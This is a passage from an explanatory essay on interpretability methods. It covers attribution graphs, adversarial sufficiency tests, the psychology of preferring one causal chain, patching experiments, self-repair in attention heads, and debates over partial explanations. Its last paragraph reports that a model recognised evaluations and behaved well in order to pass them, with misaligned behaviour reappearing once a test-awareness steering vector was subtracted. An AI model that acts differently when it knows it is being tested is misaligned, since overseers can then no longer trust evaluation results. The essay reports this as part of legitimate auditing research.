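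| Treatment of the subcomponents | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Strength equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The figure for this decomposition can be 27% or 8%, depending on the mask. The adversary makes the range much wider. The KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

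The direction of the change also varies between sentences. Random strengths raised the small graph's score on the princess sentence from 0.895 to 0.969 but lowered it on the lady sentence from 0.895 to 0.275. A researcher who tests only one sentence could easily draw the wrong general conclusion about which test is harder.

These results come from one small model, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites Zhang and Nanda (2024), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, which found that similar tests are sensitive to how researchers set them up. Another study by Méloux and colleagues, on the variance of a popular circuit-finding method, supports this. A sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers did to everything outside the circuit.

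### Is the adversary a fair test?

The adversary can choose combinations of masks that would never occur in normal use. Circuits that play no real role on a prompt still add a little random interference, and the adversary can make many of these small effects add up until they change the output. A test that counts this as failure could reject descriptions that most people would consider correct.

The Goodfire researchers accept part of this objection. They describe a theoretical case in which full robustness is too much to ask, and say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform on the inputs they care about. They also argue that the "inactive" circuits are slightly involved, so a description that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful, and that the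 gain in brevity is usually worth this loss.

They keep the test strict because a weak one accepts absurd explanations. Someone could invent a separate component for every sentence in a dataset and design each to reproduce the model's output on that sentence. Each component would score perfectly with the others off, but together they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The strict test rules this out by requiring the output to stay the same when other components are partly on. This requirement also means that explanations of two sentences can be combined without either one failing.

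The evidence against the small graphs is stronger for the bracket than for the princess. For the bracket, an ordinary ablation, with no adversary, nearly eliminated the prediction when it removed layer 1's attention outputs from the original model. For the princess, the main evidence is that the adversary lowered the probability below 0.0005. This is less conclusive because a graph with six subcomponents leaves almost the whole network for the adversary to exploit, so it would probably fail even if many of the omitted subcomponents had little effect in normal use. The robust graph did much better under the same kind of attack, but the researchers had optimised it to resist such attacks.

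The adversary is too limited in that it can turn a subcomponent down but can't give it a value from a different input. In the two-copy example, it could reduce B from 1 to 0 but never raise it from 0 to 1, so the circuits {A} and {B} would each pass. A robust graph is less likely to omit parts that interfere with the answer, but it can still omit a backup route that produces the same answer. Finding that route requires a different kind of test.

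The robust graphs are also incomplete. Under the adversary, the 150 subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.443, below the original 0.586, and the researchers say the graph still misses some of the relevant computation. They didn't try to understand all 150. They expect the same problem to affect many published circuits, since much of the field tests circuits only with everything else turned off. The prediction is reasonable, but they tested only a few prompts in one four-layer model.

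Even an attribution graph with every relevant node would give only the strength of each connection on one prompt, not the function that turns a node's inputs into its output. Nobody could calculate the model's prediction from the graph alone. The strengths can also mislead, because the study's method estimates influence from the effects of small changes to a component's input. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, such changes have almost no effect, so the method can assign a weak edge to a connection whose removal would matter a great deal.

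## Why do readers settle on one causal chain?

An attribution graph shows many paths, but written accounts usually follow only one. Psychologists have long studied a similar choice, in which people see several possible causes of an event and pick the explanation they find best. Participants in these studies diagnosed imaginary diseases, judged criminal cases and rated answers to everyday questions. A search found no experiments on how people read attribution graphs, so whether these results apply to those readers is untested.

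### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked university students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. Two other diseases each cause one of the symptoms, so an alien with both diseases would look the same. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

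Choosing the single disease is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally rare. In a further experiment, 144 participants, 18 in each of eight conditions, were told how many aliens had each disease. In one condition, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, 268 had the second and 280 had the third. By chance, about 100 aliens would have both the second and the third, which makes the pair twice as probable as the single disease. Even so, 67% of participants in that condition chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as probable, 39% did.

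Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices, which amounts to

ln(odds of choosing the single disease) = 1.306 + 0.795 × ln(P(single) ÷ P(pair))

A person who went only by the frequencies would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope is not significantly different from 1, so as a group the participants did respond to the frequencies. The constant measures their bias, which amounts to treating the single disease as about four times as likely as the frequencies justified (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The left side is zero, meaning the group would split evenly, when the pair is about five times as probable as the single disease.

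Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. When Lombrozo gave the participants a problem that required the same calculation, 69% solved it, and those who did were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

Another 108 participants saw pictures of individual aliens instead of totals and later estimated how common each disease had been. In the condition where the pair was twice as probable as the single disease, the single disease's true frequency was about 7%. People who had chosen it as their explanation estimated 19% on average, while people who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. If readers of graphs behave the same way, someone who has settled on one causal chain will tend to remember it as stronger than it was.

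The bias shrank when Lombrozo gave participants the relevant number. In the last experiment, with 48 participants, some learned that about 73 aliens had both diseases and 50 had the single disease. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% of an earlier group that had to work out the 73 for themselves. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a weaker effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes experiments with 2,820 participants, in which people preferred simple causes when they had no statistics, but the preference often shrank or reversed when they did. Published circuits rarely come with path shares, so their readers lack comparable statistics.

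### Counting only the unexplained causes

The alien puzzle doesn't show what people count when they judge an explanation to be simple. They might count every cause in it, or only the causes that nothing else in the explanation accounts for. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated these possibilities with two arrangements of invented diseases:

- In the chain, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. Participants chose between "Hummel's caused Tritchet's" and "Tritchet's arose by itself".
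- In the diamond, Hummel's can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, which together cause the symptoms. Participants chose between "Hummel's caused the other two" and "the other two arose independently".

Someone who prefers the explanation with the fewest causes should leave Hummel's out in both the chain and the diamond. Someone who prefers the fewest unexplained causes should be indifferent in the chain, where there is one unexplained cause with or without Hummel's, and should include Hummel's in the diamond, where it reduces the number of unexplained causes from two to one. Of the 36 participants in the analysis, 44% of those who saw the chain included Hummel's, compared with 83% of those who saw the diamond.

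In a larger experiment, 291 participants first saw how often the diseases occurred together in 120 aliens. In the chain, their choices followed those frequencies, with no detectable penalty for the extra link. In the diamond, they favoured the explanation with one starting cause as if they had given it a prior probability of 69%. Only 8% of the justifications mentioned simplicity, and some of those supported the other explanation. Researchers who are asked why they chose a particular chain might not mention simplicity either.

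Pacer and Lombrozo also tested whether choosing an explanation changes what people remember, by having 168 participants choose one either before or after estimating the frequencies. When the evidence didn't favour the explanation with one starting cause, people who chose it before estimating misremembered the evidence as more supportive than people who estimated first did, so making the choice contributed to the error.

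Across the four experiments, the researchers excluded roughly half of the people they recruited for failing comprehension checks. The main results held when they relaxed the checks. Their interpretation is less settled. Chu and Tenenbaum built a model of the key findings in which ordinary probabilistic reasoning explains one form of the preference, so that form need not be a mistake.

### Tokens and error nodes as starting causes

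The starting causes in an attribution graph are the nodes without inputs, which are tokens and error nodes. The four starting causes in the invented graph for "Austin" are "Dallas", "capital", an early error node and a late one. The table compares four accounts of that graph using both ways of counting.

| What the account includes | Starting causes | All causes | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
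| The chain Dallas, Texas-1, Say-1 | 1 | 3 | 0.084 |
| Every path from Dallas | 1 | 6 | 0.392 |
| Every path from Dallas or "capital" | 2 | 7 | 0.542 |
| Every path | 4 | 9 | 1.000 |

If readers of graphs behave like Pacer and Lombrozo's participants, we can infer that a long chain from one token should appeal to them as much as a short one, even though each added link usually lowers the chain's path share, and that they should resist adding "capital", because it is a second starting cause.

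Error nodes should be the ones readers leave out most often. Each is an unexplained cause by construction, so including it makes an explanation less simple, however much influence it has. A real graph can have an error node at every layer and token position, and a reader who wants few starting causes has a reason to drop them all.

But the preference for few starting causes doesn't by itself favour a single path. The chain and the set of all paths from Dallas both have one starting cause, so readers who count only starting causes should accept either, though the full set covers more than four times as much influence. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people might begin to count every cause when there are very many candidates, because attention and memory are limited. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes has that many candidates, but nobody has tested the suggestion on one.

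Their last experiment, with 117 participants, bears on which token a reader would pick. The evidence was always two to one against the explanation with a single starting cause. When Hummel's disease had only a weak tendency to produce the other two, 52.5% still chose that explanation, compared with the 33% that the frequencies alone would predict. More people chose it as the tendency grew stronger. A token with thick arrows leading out of it may therefore attract a reader more than its total influence warrants.

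### When people prefer more causes

In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer contrast Lombrozo's result with research in which people preferred complex explanations. In that research, 235 people each rated one of 24 answers to everyday questions, taken from an internet forum where users explain things in plain language. Answers with more starting causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), the reverse of what Pacer and Lombrozo found. The average number of steps from a starting cause to the outcome was almost unrelated to ratings (a correlation of 0.08), which agrees with Pacer and Lombrozo's result for chains.

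A follow-up with 90 participants used explanations that the researchers had written or adapted. Each of six questions had two explanations with different mechanisms and a third that simply joined them. On average, participants rated the joined version higher than the separate ones for all six questions, but it clearly beat the better of the two for only three. Of the 90 participants, 75 rated the joined versions higher overall.

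In the alien puzzles, participants have to work out which diseases are present, and each extra disease is another assumption that might be false. But in the everyday task, they appear to accept the listed causes as true and judge how fully those causes account for the outcome. One popular answer even attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, though the rate had risen slightly.

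Circuit readers are closer to the second situation. The graph already shows which features were active, so readers can add one to their explanation without a further guess about whether it was there. On this evidence, they might well welcome a second or third path if shown one.

Later work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which people show each preference. Zemla et al. (2023) found in five experiments that people prefer simple explanations less strongly when the explanations include mechanisms, as accounts of circuits do. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found that the preference for one cause was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when two causes were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. The Dallas prompt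 resembles the modest case, since the place and the word "capital" together produce one answer. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) found that preschool children favoured one cause, while adults on the same task relied on probability alone.

Other findings suggest that readers may prefer simple accounts. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people expect simple explanations to be more likely before seeing the data and complex ones to fit the data better. They found a stronger preference for simplicity in deterministic and physical systems, and readers may think of a computer program as deterministic. Lim and Oppenheimer argue that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. An output such as "Austin" is a single word, so a short chain could seem adequate even though the computation behind it is large.

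According to *Inside Ockham's Razor*, the preference for simplicity is "quite robust" in puzzles like the alien one, but its mechanisms are poorly understood. The experiments therefore give a plausible reason for leaving out error nodes and a weaker reason for leaving out parallel paths.

### Reasoning forward and backward

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that people neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. This held in all three studies, in which medical professionals answered questions about mental illness, and undergraduates answered questions about goals and actions or about how causes pass along their effects.

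For an invented example, suppose that a cause produces an effect 60% of the time by itself, and other causes produce it 50% of the time whether or not the first is present. The chance of the effect when the first cause is present is then

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

Someone who forgets the other causes of the result will answer 0.6, and so will think the named cause is less reliable than it is. Similarly, someone told that "Dallas" activates Texas features and that these promote "Austin" might expect the model to stop answering "Austin" without the Texas features, because they hadn't thought of the shortcut.

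Patel and colleagues write that people who trace circuits often search backward from the output. Fernbach and colleagues found that people remember alternatives when they reason in this direction. Papers usually present the finding in the opposite direction, from prompt to answer. The person who traced the circuit may therefore have had other routes in mind that a reader is less likely to consider.

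Searching backward doesn't reliably keep readers from settling on one chain, though. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) gave people a diagnostic problem in which they could look up each piece of information needed to weigh a hypothesis against an alternative. A majority didn't look up the information about the alternative on their own. A reader who traces a graph backward by following only the strongest edge at each step is in much the same position, since the other edges are available but take effort to inspect.

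### Evidence that fits a story

Jurors also have to reduce a mass of evidence to one account. For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) recruited people from jury pools and had each person decide on verdicts individually. They proposed that jurors first arrange the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits the story best. In a law review article, Hastie and Pennington write that evidence reaches jurors in a scrambled order, and that jurors base their decision on the summary they construct, not on the raw evidence.

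In later experiments, the two researchers changed how easily people could construct a story from a case, and this affected the verdicts. Evidence in chronological or story order was more persuasive than evidence in random order. People in every condition had the same facts and remembered them equally well, so the effect came from how the facts fitted together.

An attribution graph is like evidence presented out of order, and a diagram of supernodes is like a story made from that evidence. Once a researcher has drawn the diagram, they are likely to base later conclusions on it and use it to choose which features to test. A chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" reads as a sequence of events, but a feature that slightly raises the score of every capital city has no obvious place in that sequence.

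The comparison is imperfect because a juror must choose among a few verdicts, and a story can have several causes that converge on one event. The trial studies are evidence that people favour coherent accounts, but they don't show that people want those accounts to have only one causal chain.

### What the tools make easy to tell

Many of the choices are made before any reader sees the result. Ameisen and colleagues designed their interface for tracing key paths, so it is less suited to adding up hundreds of weak ones. Neuronpedia shows a card for each feature and, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes, lets users pin supernodes to the display. An error node has no feature behind it, so there are no example texts from which to write a label. A researcher can report only its layer, its position and the size of its effect.

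Labelling features also takes work, so people label the nodes they already think matter. The named features are then the easiest to mention. In the invented graph, someone who named only Texas-1 and Say-1 could describe one chain of features. Texas-2 and Texas-3 have nearly the same function, but describing their paths would take either two more names or a label for the whole group.

Some researchers leave error nodes out of the graph altogether. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its graph as token embeddings, active features and output logits. It then drops edges below a fixed size, and human experts derive the final circuit from what is left. Someone working from such a graph can't see how much of the output comes from activity that the features failed to capture, so nothing reminds them to mention it.

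Automation could strengthen the selection for clear sequences. Patel and colleagues suggest that a language model that annotates graphs could search widely for interesting ones. If a graph counts as interesting because its groups form a clear sequence, a wider search would find more clear sequences, whatever share of the studied model's computations they represent.

The need for a short account probably matters too, although no study of how length limits affect circuit papers was found either. A caption or an abstract has room for little more than what Ameisen and colleagues call a simplified story. In the invented graph, the direct edge from the late error node has the largest share of any path. An accurate sentence about it would read "something unidentified in a late layer raised the score of 'Austin'". The chain through Texas has less than half that share but is much easier to write about.

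## What does intervening on the named path show?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers test it by intervening on the original model. They suppress or amplify a feature and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely, those features matter to the answer. The experiment gives much less evidence about any one path, because suppressing or amplifying a feature changes every path through it.

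### Constrained patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to the MLP outputs of many layers, which makes it awkward to switch off. If a researcher subtracted its contribution at every layer while the model ran, the change at layer 2 would already alter what the real MLP computes at layer 3. Subtracting the feature again at layer 3 would count part of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

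1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a range of layers and a steering factor M. A factor of 0 ablates the feature, and −1 reverses it.
3. In each layer ℓ of the range, edit the recorded MLP output y(ℓ). If the feature's activation is a and it writes the vector d(ℓ) there, the new output is y(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ).
4. Run the model again from the last layer of the range, holding the MLP outputs in the range at their edited values and the attention patterns at their recorded ones.
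5. Measure the change in later features and in the output.

Only the layers after the range can respond to the edit. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature that reads from the model at layer 3 receives a different input, but the fixed MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite most or all of the effects.

The choice of range therefore affects the result. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features work mainly through groups such as "say _A" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the range reached layer 13, then shrink as the range began to cover these groups. They also describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range. This includes the knock-on effects, but errors build up because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity.

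### Why direct edges pass the test

Steering changes the source's activation but not the linear weight on the edge, because the attention patterns stay the same. The change in the target's input can therefore be calculated from the numbers that produced the edge. In the earlier example of a feature with a total input of 4, ablating the source that supplies +3 lowers the total to 1, and reversing that source lowers it to −2.

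Ameisen and colleagues write that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in these experiments, and that the result is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where the target reads its input. Suppose the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. If a researcher inhibits A, B is almost certain to drop, so the informative results are the changes in C and in the word's probability.

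So for the Dallas prompt, if suppressing "Dallas" weakens the Texas features, that is poor evidence for the graph to the extent that "Dallas" connects directly to those features. A change in the features for saying "Austin", or in the answer, is better evidence.

### A node carries more than one path

Even a change in the answer doesn't identify the path. In the invented graph for "Austin", assume that all the weights are positive and that there are no thresholds, so that removing a node removes exactly the influence that passes through it:

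| Silenced | Share of the output lost |
|---|---|
| Texas-1 | 0.28 |
| Say-1 | 0.30 |
| Texas-1 and Say-1 | 0.46 |
| Dallas | 0.392 |

These experiments are supposed to confirm the chain from Dallas through Texas-1 and Say-1, which carries 0.084. Silencing Texas-1 removes that chain and five other paths, some of which go through Say-2 or straight from Texas-1 to the output. Three of the six paths start at the early error node, and together they also carry 0.084. The experiment therefore supports paths that start from unexplained activity as much as the chain in the report.

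The loss would still be 0.28 if Texas-1 sent its whole effect through Say-2 and none through Say-1, so the result would be the same for an explanation that names the right feature but the wrong path.

### How well do the predictions hold up?

The best overall figure for the graphs is the rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and ablation effects, described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues applied each ablation over the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary. They compared only the sizes of the effects, because influence has no sign. The two rankings share about half of their variance, and some of that agreement probably comes from direct edges, which pass this test almost automatically.

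They also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same small change to it and to the original model, then compared how the activity in each shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. The normalised error was about 0.4. Agreement worsened with every further layer, gradually for the direction of the shift and severely for its size. Larger transcoders matched the size less well.

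The graph's predictions are most reliable over short distances, where the test is easiest to pass. A long chain depends on predictions many layers ahead, which Ameisen and colleagues report are much less accurate. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". Their case studies mostly succeeded anyway, but those experiments checked the direction of an effect and seldom its exact size.

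### Choices that favour confirmation

Several choices in the steering experiments make a positive result more likely. Ameisen and colleagues disclose all of them:

- They often set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero doesn't change the output enough.
- They usually steer whole supernodes.
- They try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect.

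The result of an intervention depends most on steering strength, and strong steering can make a minor feature look important. In the invented graph, a steering factor of M changes the output by (1 − M) times the node's influence. Steering Texas-2 at −5 would change the output by 0.36, although its influence is only 0.06. Ablating Texas-1, which has more than four times the influence, would change the output by only 0.28.

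In the acronym graph, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on "DAG", but the effect was visible at a factor of −5. The reversal had little effect partly because the "say _A" group contains one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and because "say _A" acts mostly through "say DA_". These are reasonable grounds for using a stronger intervention, but they also mean that the result at −5 can't show how much "say _A" contributed at its normal strength.

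Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to steer so strongly because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph is right about it. Missing or duplicate features could carry the rest of the signal. But they would also need strong steering if another path were producing the answer. So when ablation has little effect and strong steering has a large one, the named path may be one of several.

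Similarly, steering a supernode can confirm that Texas features matter as a group, which is often the more useful claim, but it doesn't test a chain through one of them. Choosing the layer range with the largest effect is harder to defend, because the largest of several measurements tends to overstate the typical one. Reporting the effect at every strength and layer range tested, along with the effect of steering random features the same way, would show how much these choices matter.

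### When a real cause looks unimportant

Interventions can also make a path look less important than it is. The standard example comes from the 26-head circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues first described in 2022, which GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. Three of the heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed these three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

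Wang and colleagues had found eight other heads that take over when the name movers are missing, so this result alone doesn't show that the three heads supply only about a tenth of the answer. According to Gong and colleagues, the direct contribution of these backup heads roughly triples when the name movers are removed, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

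Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond. The gap fell by a further 0.57. This is stronger evidence than the tripling alone, because it shows that the backups' response was limiting the fall in the gap.

Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues reported it in 2023 in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda measured it in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers had some self-repair, but removing a head usually still left a small, noticeable change in the output. So an ablation in a real model is more likely to understate a component's role than to miss it.

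*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads in GPT-2 small account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. These heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, and they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. Name movers also influence where the later heads attend. Constrained patching holds attention patterns fixed, so it would block any compensation that works by redirecting attention, and could make a path look more necessary than it is when the model runs freely.

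### Backup or counterweight?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the compensating parts already oppose the removed component in the untouched model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

They tested the idea on true and false versions of the same statement in four open models. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to different values and put every value on one scale:

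λ = 2 × (m − v) ÷ Δ

Here v is the value they set, m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its original value. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value, and at λ = −1 it has its value from the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 0 gives λ = 2 × (4 − 0) ÷ (−2) = −4. The researcher meant only to remove the neuron, but this goes far past its value on the false statement, which corresponds to λ = −1. Setting a neuron to zero can therefore amount to a different dose for every neuron and prompt.

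For λ between −1 and 1, the contributions of later parts of the model changed almost linearly with λ. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those counteracted the core. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses, and these predicted the responses at two doses in between with a median error of 9% of the response range. A component that stayed inactive until the core failed would have produced a bend in the line. Below −1 the linear relationship no longer held, which is another reason for caution about steering to large negative multiples.

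The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and a check on the GPT-2 name task, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law. If the result holds more widely, an explanation of the untouched model should mention the components that oppose the named path, because they are already active and affect how much the path has to contribute.

### Causes that single tests miss

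*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why this problem goes beyond attention heads. Most interventions test whether the output would have been different without some component. Philosophers have long known that this test gives odd results when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so testing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it.

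The backup heads are a different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Researchers can find the primary head with an ordinary ablation, but they can find its backup only by removing the primary head and looking for what takes over. When both causes act at once, researchers have no obvious place to start. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated redundancy of this simultaneous kind in a large language model, where parallel contributions usually add up and so can be detected one at a time.

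Mueller also points out that even if B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output need not depend on A. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker would have survived without the boulder. In a model, A might activate B and also set off something that cancels B's effect. Confirming each link separately therefore doesn't confirm the whole chain, and Mueller recommends reading each edge as a local claim by default.

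The remedy he suggests is to activate components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. The earlier system with two copies of an input shows why. Suppose that the input is 1 and that a researcher first removes copy A alone, then starts from an input of 0 and switches on copy A alone. The table shows how much the output changes under three rules for combining the copies:

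| Rule for the output | Change from removing A | Change from switching on A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either copy is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both copies are 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of the two copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing A doesn't reveal its role under the "either" rule, and switching it on doesn't reveal its role under the "both" rule. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that methods that only remove components can't fully recover "either" connections, and methods that only restore them can't fully recover "both" connections. The paper also finds that "either" connections typically link backup paths for the same function.

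The last column is the interaction that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They show that the usual removal score is a component's own effect plus this interaction, and that the backup heads in GPT-2 score low because their interaction is negative. The problem is small when the two prompts being compared are nearly identical. The two tests' rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a task that changed one word from singular to plural, but as low as 0.15 on a version of the name task in GPT-2 medium.

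Scores for single components also don't predict the effect of removing several at once. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 attention heads lowered the correct name's lead by less than removing only the circuit's 26 heads. With the circuit removed, the other heads must, on balance, have been reducing that lead.

### Four tests for a path

A researcher needs more than one of these experiments to claim that a path is the mechanism, and not just that it matters. Each row of the table gives the result of one test on the invented graph and the result to expect if the chain through Texas-1 and Say-1 were the mechanism.

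| Test | Result in the invented graph | Expected for a single mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the path's features (Texas-1, Say-1) | loses 0.46 | loses nearly everything |
| Keep only the path's nodes (Dallas, Texas-1, Say-1) | keeps 0.284 | keeps nearly everything |
| Remove rival features (Say-2, Texas-2, Texas-3) | loses 0.26 | loses almost nothing |
| Remove combinations of the path's nodes | chain carries 0.084 | chain carries nearly everything |

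The chain fails every test, although the first result alone would look like a success. The second test also overstates the chain's contribution. Keeping the three nodes preserves the direct edges from Dallas and from Texas-1 to the output, so the result is more than three times the chain's own share. In a real model, the researcher would also sometimes have to keep the competing paths partly active, because a path can reproduce an answer in isolation but fail when the rest of the model interferes.

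The fourth test isolates the chain. Let Y be the output that remains after removing the nodes in brackets, where D is Dallas, T is Texas-1 and S is Say-1. The influence that passes through all three is

Y() − Y(D) − Y(T) − Y(S) + Y(D,T) + Y(D,S) + Y(T,S) − Y(D,T,S)

With the graph's numbers, this is 1 − 0.608 − 0.72 − 0.70 + 0.524 + 0.428 + 0.54 − 0.38 = 0.084.

The sum is exact only because the invented graph has no thresholds. In a real model, it would also include interactions such as self-repair, which have the opposite effect. Removing two nodes on the same chain causes a smaller loss than their separate losses added together (0.46 against 0.58 for Texas-1 and Say-1), while removing a component and its backup causes a larger one. If a chain had a backup, the two effects could cancel and make its nodes look independent.

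The number of runs doubles with each node, from eight for three nodes to 1,024 for ten, so researchers would need to group features first. Gong and colleagues use fewer runs to look for rival paths. They remove the known path, then remove each remaining component in turn and rank the components by how much their effect has grown. For the name movers, this ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads better than scores from the intact model did (0.941 against 0.665, where 0.5 is chance). When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which path is missing.

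There is less evidence that the method works when the backups aren't known in advance. On 12 further cases covering four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was 0.12. Finding no rival path after removing the named one is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

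## When is a one-path account acceptable, and how should it be stated?

Nobody can list every path in a large model, so every published account of a circuit leaves something out. Researchers disagree about how much it may leave out, partly because they disagree about what an attribution graph is, but more because they want to use the explanation for different purposes. One path can be enough to change the model's answer, but it is almost never enough to show that the model had no hidden reason for giving that answer.

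### What researchers claim for their graphs

Ameisen and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses about behaviour to test on the original model, and they judge a method by how well it produces valid ones. By that standard, the chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" is a successful explanation if the Texas step exists and affects the answer, even if the model also reaches the answer by other routes.

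They also defend explanations that fail a test of necessity, a notion they call "somewhat restrictive". A mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output would stay the same without it, especially when several mechanisms work in parallel. For example, removing the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small barely changes the model's preference for the right name, but an explanation without them would be wrong about how the model normally arrives at that name. This justifies including a path that isn't necessary, but not leaving out the parallel paths, which are often the reason it isn't necessary.

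Their stated ideal is much stricter than their case studies. They would like to predict accurately how a change to any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but a single chain yields only a few such predictions.

In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues compare interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to biology. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model, so understanding them is more like natural science than engineering. Biologists describe life at the level of molecules, whole systems or ecologies, depending on their purpose, and Lindsey and colleagues expect interpretability to need a similar mix of descriptions. On this view, an incomplete explanation can still be good for its level.

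In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues also call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms, because each one covers a single prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Similarly, "The model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin" reads like a description of what the model usually does, but one graph is only evidence of what it did on one prompt.

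Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets a higher standard. It argues that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation, since nobody can calculate the output from the graph alone. A full explanation would be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the one the network runs. The paper still uses attribution graphs to give a basic picture of how information flows. It also proposes a decomposition with adjustable detail, from a short description of only the most important parts to a long one that fully recovers the model's performance. Such a scale would let a reader see how close a one-path account is to the short end, but the current method provides it only to a limited extent.

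All three groups therefore accept partial explanations. They describe a graph as a hypothesis, a trace or a picture of information flow, and none of these descriptions supports the claim that the model produces its answer through a single chain.

### Is usefulness the right test?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they no longer aim to fully reverse engineer neural networks. They now pick problems that matter for AI safety and measure progress with "proxy tasks", concrete tests on today's models that stand in for a goal they can't yet study directly.

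Nanda and colleagues' main example of a case where "partial understanding sufficed" is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activity that they associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

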